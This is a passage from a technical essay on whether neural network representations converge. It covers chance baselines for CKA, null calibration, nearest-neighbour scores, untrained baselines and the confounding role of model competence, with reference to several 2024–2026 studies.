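Another part of the hypothesis is that bigger models have a stronger simplicity bias. Huh's thesis offers some evidence that this is true of deeper models. Huh trained ReLU networks of different depths to reproduce linear functions of rank 1, 4, 16, 32 and 64. Shallow networks reached zero training loss. Deeper ones did worse, especially on high-rank functions, even though Huh tried a wide range of training settings.

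The result is consistent with a stronger preference for low rank in deep networks, but it doesn't show that this preference makes networks converge. The deep networks failed to fit the data, whereas the hypothesis is about a bias toward some solutions over others that fit equally well. Difficult optimization could also explain the failure. And this experiment added layers, whereas most experiments on convergence vary size by widening them.

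Two-layer linear networks don't support the claim for width. Once the hidden layer is wide enough for the task, the smallest weight norm for a given function is the same at every width, and so is the resulting kernel. Dropout at a fixed rate even becomes weaker as width grows. With squared error, its penalty is proportional to the sum, over hidden units, of each unit's average squared activation times its squared outgoing weights. If we duplicate every unit and halve the outgoing weights, the outputs don't change but this penalty falls by half.

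The bias might still have a larger effect on similarity in a wide network, because there are more solutions for it to rule out. This could happen without the preference itself getting stronger, so the two claims need different experiments. If the preference gets stronger, unpenalized training should end closer to the minimum-norm solution as width grows. If wide networks only have more alternative solutions, removing the bias could cause a larger drop in similarity even if the distance from that minimum stayed the same.

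The experimenter would measure this distance by training students of several widths to match one teacher, recording their weight norms, and then reducing those norms as far as possible without changing the outputs. The proportion by which the norm falls indicates how far training stopped from the simplest solution, where simplest means lowest norm. Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates similarity scores, so the experimenter would also need to correct the scores for chance at each width. The experimenter could then widen the networks without strengthening the bias by adjusting weight decay to keep this proportion the same at every width. If similarity still rose with width, a stronger bias could not be the reason.

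## The case that measurement and architecture explain much of the similarity

A rival view is that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurement and the shared architecture. A rise in similarity with width supports the Capacity or the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis only if the score would otherwise have stayed flat, which is often not the case. Some scores rise with width even for unrelated representations. Networks with the same architecture can also have similar representations before training, and the choice of test inputs can raise or lower the score.

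### Chance similarity grows with width

Imagine two networks that respond to each of $n$ inputs with $d$ independent random numbers, all with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited inputs, their CKA would be 0. With a finite number, each unit in one network has a small accidental correlation with each unit in the other. CKA squares these correlations, so positive and negative ones add up instead of cancelling, and there are $d^2$ of them. Gröger and colleagues prove that the squared covariances sum to $d^2/(n-1)$ on average. CKA divides this sum by the size of each network's own covariances, and for normally distributed numbers the result is roughly

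$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, this baseline is 0.11 at width 128, 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096. In real networks the units are correlated, so the effective number of directions replaces $d$ and the baseline is lower. It still rises with width in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 images, the level that chance could reach had a correlation of 0.88 with the two networks' combined width.

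Width also inflates the scores of networks that do share some structure. Gröger and colleagues analyse two representations that each mix a shared signal with private noise. They prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, even if the shared signal is weak. If the true CKA, with unlimited inputs, is $s$, the value measured in this model with $n$ inputs and width $d$ is roughly $(ns+d)/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, a true similarity of 0.25 is measured as 0.33 at width 128, 0.63 at width 1,024 and 0.85 at width 4,096. An experimenter would see the score rise smoothly toward 1, much as averaging predicts, although the true similarity never changed.

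The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. In this model, chance CKA falls below 0.05 once there are more than 19 times as many inputs as units, or about 19,500 inputs for a width of 1,024. The mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't need this remedy because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

### The best of many layers

Depth inflates scores in a different way. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper networks even if every match is due to chance.

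Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of layer pairs and $\sigma$ reflects how much chance scores vary. This bound grows slowly, by about a quarter between 144 pairs and 2,304. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score than there are pairs. But deeper models are usually wider too, and greater width raises all the CKA scores from which the maximum is taken.

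Neither effect can account for the original vision-language score of 0.16, since the chance level is about 0.01. If the inputs behave independently, the score for one pair of unrelated layers typically differs from that level by only about 0.001, so the best of several hundred pairs would score about 0.013. Real chance scores probably vary more, because some inputs are near neighbours of many others, but 0.16 is still far above anything the layer search could produce by chance.

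### Shuffling the inputs to find the baseline

Formulas like these depend on assumptions about the activations. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance level from the networks themselves, with a method that they call null calibration:

1. Compute the observed score, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle one network's representations among the inputs, so that a photograph of a cat may be paired with a caption about a lorry, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times or more.
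3. Sort the observed and shuffled scores together, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\; 0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1.

A score no higher than $\tau$ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling doesn't change the geometry of each representation, so the baseline reflects the networks' actual widths and the correlations among their units. In the example with a shared signal, $\tau$ is close to $d/(n+d)$, and the formula brings scores of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.85 back to about 0.25.

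If the reported score is the best over many layer pairs, the baseline must include the same search. The experimenter applies the same shuffle to every layer of one network, searches all the pairs again and records the maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result still gives deeper networks higher scores, as Gröger and colleagues found when they tried it on unrelated random layers.

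### What calibration does to the 2024 trend

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the vision-language comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level of CKA could vary a great deal. For each score, they calculated how closely it followed the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

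| Score | Correlation with capability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA removes the bias that comes from having few inputs. Procrustes similarity measures how well one representation fits the other after the best rotation. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

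Much of the trend in whole-kernel similarity therefore came from width and the layer search, while the trend in shared neighbours did not. Whether any of the whole-kernel trend remains depends on which version of the score one trusts, since linear CKA keeps a correlation of 0.45 and unbiased CKA keeps none. A correlation measures how consistently similarity rises, not how much it rises. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, so they provide much less independent evidence about language-model capability than 204 independent pairs would.

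All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so these models do share whole-kernel structure. Calibration does, however, cast doubt on whether this similarity grows as the models improve.

Gröger and colleagues use these results to propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are near neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They write that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because if two kernels match completely, their neighbours also match. The reverse isn't true, because two networks can give an input the same neighbours but place them at very different distances.

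They also argue that models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs within a short distance of each other. At the shortest distance they tried, this score was near 1 before calibration and near 0 afterwards. That is weak evidence of disagreement, because at that distance almost no input has another within range, so there is little to compare. At longer distances, the models agreed more than they would by chance.

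### The same neighbours among millions of inputs

Whether ten nearest neighbours are "local" depends on the size of the collection searched. They are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 images, but the closest 0.00007 per cent of 15 million. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, up to a million further pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a set of captioned web images.

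For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew, and the single-neighbour score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When Koepke and colleagues increased $k$ along with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1 per cent, the score stayed stable. They illustrate the effect of collection size with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may choose the same loosely related item because nothing better is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so both find good matches but choose different items.

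A larger collection might lower the score for any two models. To check this, Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of language models and pairs of vision models in the same way. Scores for these pairs fell by at most a factor of two, while the nearest-neighbour score between vision and language models fell by a factor of about 50. The vision-language score still fell when they chose the best layers afresh for each collection size. It also fell when they replaced the captions of a million images with detailed descriptions averaging 478 words, although the longer descriptions raised the scores overall.

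Calibration doesn't detect this problem. A score of 0.008 means that two models share, on average, less than 1 per cent of an item's closest neighbours. With 15 million items, that is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so it would easily pass a test for significance.

The trend with capability also depends on how many items and neighbours are compared. Among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but the trend returned when $k$ covered the closest 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are coarse and mostly reflect broad categories. This is a stronger objection to calling the agreement "local" than to the result itself, since the calibrated trend among 1,024 items still needs explaining.

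### What vision and language models agree about

To find out what the models have in common, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of various lengths for the ImageNet validation set, in which every photograph has a class label. They measured similarity with CKA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. They used the agreement between good vision models as a ceiling. Similarity between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of that ceiling in CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent in RSA.

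The gap arises because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most. For one pair of models, the three strongest directions accounted for 80 per cent of the CKA weight. Koepke and colleagues measured an RSA of 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Models of the same modality had similar representations along the weaker directions, so those directions were not just noise.

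Koepke and colleagues describe this as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine structure, but their RSA results don't show a clear difference between the two. Within single classes, where the comparison should be finest, agreement between vision and language reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling set by agreement among vision models. Between class averages it was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar vision pair. Relative to that ceiling, vision and language models therefore agree about as well within classes as between classes. The evidence for a loss of fine structure comes mainly from comparing nearest neighbours in large collections.

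Shuffling inputs within groups, which Gröger and colleagues recommend when the inputs come in clusters, could test this more directly. If an experimenter shuffled photographs only within their ImageNet classes, the baseline would include all the agreement that comes from recognizing the class, and any score above it would have to come from finer distinctions.

### Many captions for one image

The original comparison gave each image one caption. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this using two datasets, one with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

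Here the fall comes from a fault in the score, as Koepke and colleagues conclude. If 11 other images came from the same prompt as a given image, they can fill all ten places on its list of neighbours. The prompt occurs only once in the text collection after duplicates are removed, so its ten neighbours have to be other prompts. The overlap could therefore be zero even if the two models agreed perfectly about which prompts are alike. CKA and RSA barely changed on the same data. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added, and between 0.47 and 0.50 as captions were added.

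No single similarity score is safe to rely on alone. CKA rises with network width when there are too few inputs, and the nearest-neighbour score falls when one network gets more versions of each input than the other.

### Whether newer language models continue the trend

Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that similarity keeps rising as language models improve. They fitted a line to the 19 language models from the original study and tested it on 36 newer ones. On two benchmarks of text prediction and common sense, the line retained some predictive value, with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and 0.30. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, $R^2$ was between −0.58 and −1.75, so the line predicted similarity worse than the newer models' average would have.

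With calibrated CKA and RSA, the trend line did not hold on any of the six benchmarks. The CKA trend was already weak, explaining at most about a third of the variation even among the original models. Similarity might also have levelled off because the vision models stayed the same. Koepke and colleagues found the plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they leave improving both kinds of model together to future work.

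Huh and colleagues had already acknowledged that captions and images carry different information, and that this would limit how similar their representations could become. The new results suggest that short captions don't fully explain the limit, because on ImageNet the gains from longer captions stopped at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, an originator of the Platonic hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements.

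### Similarity on one dataset and another

Even a well-calibrated score describes the networks only on the inputs the experimenter chose. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) measured how far results carry over from one dataset to another. They computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, aircraft and medical images. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.

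The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so the ranking of model pairs carries over fairly well but not completely. The training objective affected this consistency most. The ranking was most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent when an image classifier was paired with a model trained on images and captions. Model size mattered less, and architecture hardly at all. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on labels or captions ties a representation to particular categories, which don't help with images outside those categories.

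These results are about consistency, and a group of models can be consistent without being especially similar. The image-text models, not the self-supervised ones, had the most similar representations. Training objective was also confounded with training data, since only image-text models had learned from the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues point out this problem, which also affects the original survey.

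They also compared the similarity of two models' representations with the gap between the models' accuracies. On datasets that cover one kind of object, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. A survey that used only flowers would support the Platonic hypothesis much more strongly than one that used only ImageNet.

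The choice of test images can also reverse the result of a controlled experiment. When Li and colleagues trained two classifiers with more classes in common, the networks' similarity, measured by CKA, fell on images like those they were trained on and rose on unfamiliar images of digits. Experimenters should therefore choose several test sets in advance, including some unlike the training data, and report the result for each.

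### Untrained networks as a second baseline

Shuffling estimates how similar two representations would look if their inputs were unrelated, but not how similar they would be if neither network had learned anything. An untrained image network still tends to give similar activations to images with similar pixels, and an untrained language model gives similar average activations to captions that share many words. Two untrained networks of the same design can therefore represent the same inputs as similar. Because this similarity depends on the correct pairing, calibration doesn't remove it from the score.

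Random linear layers show how large the effect can be. If the inputs consist of $p$ independent numbers with equal variance, two random layers of width $d$ have a CKA of about

$$\frac{d}{d+p}$$

even with unlimited test inputs. For $p = 100$, this is 0.39 at width 64 and 0.91 at width 1,024. The rise comes entirely from averaging over random units. Calibration would leave it in place, and an experimenter without an untrained baseline could mistake it for convergence through learning.

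In a simulation that appears to contradict this, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. For linear layers, the formula gives a value near zero only when the inputs vary in many more directions than the layer has units. Photographs and text have far more structure than independent random numbers, so untrained networks may not score zero on them.

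The untrained networks should have the same architecture, width and initialization scheme as the trained ones, with different seeds. Subtracting the untrained similarity score from the trained one would be misleading, because training replaces the initial geometry instead of adding to it. The untrained score can even be higher, as researchers found for some language models in 2026.

Making three comparisons is more informative: trained networks with each other, untrained networks with each other, and trained networks with untrained ones. If trained networks resemble each other much more than they resemble untrained ones, they have probably learned something in common. If all three similarity scores are about equal, the architecture and the inputs are enough to explain them.

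### Which experiments need which baseline

An experiment that varies width needs two baselines at every width: the similarity expected by chance and the similarity of untrained networks. If hidden size goes from 64 to 1,024 and CKA is computed on 1,000 inputs, the chance level could rise from about 0.06 to 0.5, and the similarity of untrained networks would probably rise too. Uncalibrated CKA could therefore rise by 0.4 without any convergence. An experiment that adds layers also has to either include the layer search in the baseline or compare layers chosen in advance.

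An experiment that varies the number of tasks is much safer, because width, depth and the untrained networks are the same in every condition. Extra tasks may lead a layer to use more directions, which would raise the chance level somewhat, but the layer's width limits how high it can go. For Park's networks, with 128 units, chance CKA would be at most about 0.025 if the comparison covered all 5,075 cities, far too little to explain a rise to 0.85.

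Tests of simplicity bias keep width fixed, but a penalty that favours low rank reduces the number of directions in use, which lowers the similarity expected by chance. Uncalibrated CKA could then understate the penalty's effect, because the drop in chance similarity would partly offset any real gain.

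## Whether competence is a confounder, a mediator or a result

Even when similarity still rises after these corrections, competence usually rises too. A network can learn more useful features from more tasks, greater width gives it room for them, and better regularization can improve its performance on new data. More competent networks also tend to have more similar representations. Huh and colleagues found this among 78 vision models, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for vision models grouped by their performance on ImageNet.

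Task breadth, model size and simplicity bias might make representations converge only by improving performance, in which case any other way of reaching the same performance would produce the same convergence. Or they might cause convergence and improve performance separately. Comparing only equally competent networks can give the wrong answer about which explanation is correct.

### What holding competence fixed would do

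Tasks, width and regularization affect competence, which in turn affects representational similarity, if competence is a mediator. Holding competence fixed blocks that influence, so a real effect of task breadth would disappear and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that breadth doesn't matter.

If competence is only a by-product, width affects both similarity and competence, but neither of these affects the other. There is then no need to hold competence fixed, and doing so can create a spurious effect.

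Competence may also be a marker of something nobody measured, such as data quality or careful tuning, that affects both competence and similarity. In a survey of existing models, developers who train on more tasks may also have cleaner data, which would make data quality a confounder. Comparing equally competent models removes only some of this confounding, because competence also reflects everything else about the models. A controlled experiment avoids the problem because the experimenter decides which networks get more tasks, regardless of data quality.

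All three diagrams could be partly right. Timing gives some evidence, because a mediator has to change before the outcome does. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) followed networks through training and found that their similarity to brain activity rose before their task performance did. If similarity between networks behaved the same way, task performance would be unlikely to produce it. But the study compared networks with brains, not with each other. Accuracy can also lag behind improvements in the loss, so a test of this kind should track both accuracy and loss.

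### Four models, two of them equally competent

Suppose four models are each trained on few tasks ($T = 0$) or many ($T = 1$), and are either narrow ($W = 0$) or wide ($W = 1$). Similarity between two seeds of the same model depends only on width, while competence depends on both width and the number of tasks.

| Tasks $T$ | Width $W$ | Competence $T + W$ | Similarity $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
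| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Similarity and competence have a covariance of 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.71, so their correlation is 0.71. A survey would find that more competent models have more similar representations, even though competence has no influence on similarity here.

Of the two models with competence 1, the one with more tasks has a similarity of 0 and the one with fewer tasks has a similarity of 1. More tasks therefore seem to make networks less alike, although the number of tasks has no effect on similarity. A model with few tasks can reach competence 1 only by being wide, so matching on competence makes tasks and width depend on each other, and the effect of width looks like an effect of tasks. Statisticians call a variable like competence a collider, because the arrows from tasks and width meet there.

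Regression has the same problem. In this example similarity equals competence minus $T$, so a regression on competence and tasks gives tasks a coefficient of −1. Leaving out competence gives the correct coefficient, 0.

Here the experimenter could hold width fixed instead. But if $W$ stood for something unmeasured, such as data quality or a lucky seed, the table would be the same and the experimenter couldn't hold $W$ fixed. Assigning tasks at random ensures a fair comparison between all the networks with many tasks and all those with few, but not between only the equally competent ones.

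The problem can arise wherever researchers adjust for performance. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that language models with more similar representations cooperate more, even after adjustment for differences in performance. That adjustment is sound only if nothing unmeasured affects both performance and cooperation.

### Ways to match competence

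Experimenters can match competence in several ways, and each changes something else.

| Method | What it equalizes | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the better network early | Accuracy | Training time and stage of learning |
| Train all networks to ceiling | Accuracy, near its maximum | Training time; differences the test can't detect remain |
| Match the loss | Average error | Number of updates; the errors may fall on different tasks |
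| Match outputs by distillation | The answer to each input | The training objective, and any difference in tasks |

Early stopping means comparing a network that is still learning with one that has finished. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) examines the mistakes of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. After 5 passes through the data, it mostly confused very dissimilar classes. After 50, it more often confused related classes, and by the end its mistakes were mainly on unusual images. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy for different reasons. In the language models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied, agreement between seeds rose, fell and rose again during training, so stopping early could raise or lower similarity.

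Once networks get almost everything right, the test can no longer detect improvement, but their representations may keep changing. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) found that after mice had learned to recognize target odours, their olfactory cortex's responses to target and non-target odours kept growing more distinct with further training, while their behaviour stayed the same. If networks' representations also keep changing, networks that reach near-perfect accuracy early will have had longer to change afterwards. An experimenter could compare the networks both after equal total training and after equal training beyond the point where each reached that accuracy.

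Networks with the same loss can still perform differently on individual tasks. Huang and colleagues' smaller language models could match larger ones on ordinary text and still fail at a rare task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that functional similarity was consistently at least as high on coarse labels as on fine ones, so networks that match when classifying animals and vehicles may still differ when classifying dog breeds.

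Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Its success depends on how one measures the match between the two networks' probabilities, even though it seems the strictest method. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows this for networks that score each label by an inner product between a last-layer representation and a vector for that label. If two such networks have last layers of the same size, use all the dimensions and give identical probabilities for every input, their last-layer representations must be related by an invertible linear map.

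Nearly identical probabilities give no such guarantee if one measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual loss in distillation, because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. Lowering a label's probability from 0.001 to 0.00001 adds only about 0.004 to the divergence but changes the logarithm of the probability by 4.6. Matching the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, the logits, works better. If $d^2$ is the mean squared distance between two networks' logits, then

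$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $m_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is the mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when the representations differ only by a linear map. The number of dimensions is $m$, and $\mu_m$ is the variance of one network's logits along the weakest of the $m$ directions they use.

On an artificial task with seven labels, students trained to match the teacher's logits and students trained to minimize KL divergence were both 99.9 per cent accurate, but their canonical correlations with the teacher were 0.999 and 0.580 respectively. On CIFAR-100, students of almost equal accuracy had correlations of about 0.77 and 0.52. The choice of loss doesn't explain all of the difference, because on the artificial task the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The students trained on KL divergence had therefore not fully minimized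 it. Experimenters should report both the loss they used and how closely the students matched the teacher.

CKA can vary even when logits match perfectly, so distillation still suits tests of regularization. It is much less suitable for testing task breadth, because if a one-task network and a three-task network both learn to copy the same teacher on all seven of Park's tasks, they no longer differ in what they were trained to do.

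### Reporting two effects

Researchers should report the total effect of adding tasks separately from the effect at matched competence. The total effect is the whole change in similarity that adding tasks causes, whether or not it happens through a change in competence. It shows whether breadth causes convergence, and estimating it requires only that the experimenter assigns the tasks and measures similarity fairly.

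The effect at matched competence is the part that remains when competence stays at a chosen level. It helps to explain how breadth works, but it needs further assumptions:

- The experimenter has accounted for everything that influences both competence and similarity.
- Both settings regularly produce networks at the chosen level, so that matching doesn't pick out unusual seeds.
- The measure of competence means the same thing in both settings.
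- The method of matching doesn't change similarity by some other route, such as training time.

The effect may also differ between levels of competence, so a report should state the level used. For the same reason, subtracting this effect from the total effect doesn't generally give the share due to competence.

Li and colleagues' experiment with shapes, digits and colours measures the total effect of task overlap. The tasks became harder as their overlap grew, because the number of classes rose from 8 or 10 to 80 or 100, and then to 800. Accuracy stayed high, but 98 per cent accuracy requires more competence with 800 classes than with 8, so comparing networks at equal accuracy doesn't show the effect of overlap at matched competence.

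### Language models that agree on problems they fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports that language models' representations are less similar on problems the models solve than on problems they fail. If representations became similar because models get things right, the reverse might be expected. Usama and Chang gave 14 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems from four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt and averaged the similarity (CKA) over all 91 pairs of models.

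Mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The nearest-neighbour score was also higher for the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. Adding two models with about 70 billion parameters narrowed the CKA gap only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.062.

This comparison varies the problems and keeps the models the same, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is about what happens as models improve. Competent models could still be more similar to each other than weak ones are on every problem, hard or easy. The same data could test this by relating each pair's similarity on all 800 problems to the two models' accuracy. These 14 models are well suited to the test because their size and accuracy are almost unrelated (a correlation of about 0.13).

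The gap between hard and easy problems may also come partly from mixing benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the difference in CKA between hard and easy problems was +0.110 for science, +0.084 for misconceptions, +0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 for mathematics. These average about 0.02, far below the 0.067 found when the benchmarks are pooled. If every model represents mathematics problems and science questions as two separate groups, that shared grouping will make CKA high for any set of problems that contains both. A more even mixture among the hard problems would then raise their CKA. Usama and Chang suggest instead that mathematics is an exception because arithmetic allows few correct methods, but they acknowledge that this needs independent testing.

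The number of problems matters less here. By the formula for chance CKA, the difference between 201 and 224 problems could account for less than 0.03 of CKA. The number matters much more for the five problems that all the models solved. With so few problems and thousands of units per layer, a CKA of 0.912 is almost uninformative.

Usama and Chang report a gap of 0.117 for four base models, which had no instruction tuning, but their averages give a gap of 0.135 (0.962 for problems that no model solved and 0.827 for those that all four solved). They probably used broader groups for the reported gap, since comparing the two hardest groups with the two easiest gives about 0.118. The pattern still looks sound in these models. The hardest group had more problems than the easiest (173 and 100), so the effect of sample size would have narrowed the gap.

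Usama and Chang also report that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a mean CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, and conclude that learning drives models apart. But 0.612 is well below the 0.897 and 0.830 they report for the same trained models, so the averages probably cover different layers. The choice of layers could reverse the conclusion, since the trained models reached 0.944 in their middle layers. For later layers, they give 0.917 in one analysis and 0.274 in another, which included only layers after the point at which a classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct. They also report a CKA of exactly 0 for the embedding layer and attribute it to different vocabularies. A simpler explanation is that every prompt ended with the same token, in which case the embeddings at that position would not vary.

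The inputs could also make untrained models look alike. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two image networks with randomized weights and found a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a fine-tuned version of it scored only 0.95. Cui and colleagues then subtracted the estimated part of each kernel that similarities among the raw images could predict. The scores fell to 0.43 for the randomized pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which reversed the order. This illustration used only 20 images, and in a larger test the correction helped mainly in early layers. For language models, a similar correction could remove the similarity due to shared words, prompt length and benchmark.

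Training networks on different tasks can also make them less alike. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), models trained on one visual task resembled untrained models more than models trained on another task. Models that learned the same task were less similar when that task was texture, the more difficult one, whereas the contravariance principle would suggest that models become more similar on harder tasks.

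Usama and Chang propose that hard problems make attention more diffuse, so that each model averages over the whole prompt in much the same way. In the six models they tested, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with absolute correlations between 0.41 and 0.48. Long prompts also make attention more diffuse, so an experimenter should compare hard and easy problems of equal length from the same benchmark.

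### Equal accuracy after different training histories

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether networks with matched accuracy also have matching representations. Pairs of small convolutional networks started from identical weights and learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. In each pair, one network trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes and then on 5 to 9, while the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

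Mutlu defined a history score as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, and counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates. Their average history score was 0.139, or an average CKA of 0.861. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. The increase is uncertain with so few pairs, but the difference between the networks' representations showed no sign of shrinking.

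The result doesn't depend on the networks first learning different digits. Another test used five pairs of networks that trained on all ten digits throughout, but one network in each pair began with upright images and the other with images rotated by 90 degrees. All five pairs met the standard for matching, with an average history score of 0.162. The two networks' representations also contained much the same information about the digits. New linear classifiers trained on them with 500 labelled examples per digit differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

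Networks matched on accuracy still behaved differently, however. After 10,000 updates, the two groups' average error rates added up to 2.9 per cent, and paired networks gave different answers on 2.7 per cent of images. If both figures come from the same images, the networks in a pair made almost none of the same mistakes. The difference between their representations may therefore partly reflect a difference in what they compute.

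Mutlu's most important omission is a baseline history score for networks with the same history. Two networks that learn the digits in the same order but receive the images in different random orders would also score above zero, so we can't tell how much of the 0.139 is due to task order and how much is ordinary variation.

If task order does have a lasting effect, simplicity bias may explain why. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) finds that large initial weights can lead to different kernels, and Mutlu's networks entered the shared phase with weights from earlier training and no weight decay to shrink them. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would show whether it removes the effect of task order. Timing may matter too. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes 2025 experiments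 in which small changes to the weights had large effects early in training and much smaller ones later, and reversing the task order changes training from the start.

A similarity of 0.86 is still high, so the study isn't evidence against a trend toward convergence. But it suggests that networks can be equally accurate and still have different representations, even when they share an architecture, initial weights and final training data.

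### Stronger models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support the view that competence drives convergence. It compared 59 models that process molecules, materials, proteins or ordinary text. The models that can predict a material's energy were tested with structures from OMat24, a dataset many of them had trained on. The more accurate a model was, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate one, UMA Medium. The weak models' representations differed from one another as well as from those of the strong models.

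Shared training data could explain much of this. Training on OMat24 should make a model more accurate on OMat24 structures, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that it also makes models more alike. Models of different architectures trained on OMat24 were more similar than models of one architecture trained on different datasets. Accuracy would then partly reflect which data a model was trained on. The trend also appears within model families, including some trained on the same data, but there accuracy rises with size.

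High accuracy doesn't guarantee similar representations. MACE-OFF predicts the energies of small molecules well but represents them differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, citing its weaker results on a more varied benchmark. The training data may again be the reason, since MACE-OFF trained on small molecules and most of the models it differs from trained on materials.

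The relation between competence and similarity changes on unfamiliar inputs. Nearly all the models made poor predictions for OMol25, a dataset of larger molecules. Their representations shared fewer near neighbours than they had for materials, but were more alike overall, and the models grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that on such inputs the models produce similar representations that leave out much of the relevant information. Networks can therefore be alike because they all lack the same information, and a researcher who measured only whole-kernel similarity could mistake this for convergence on a better model of the world.

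## Designs that vary all three causes together

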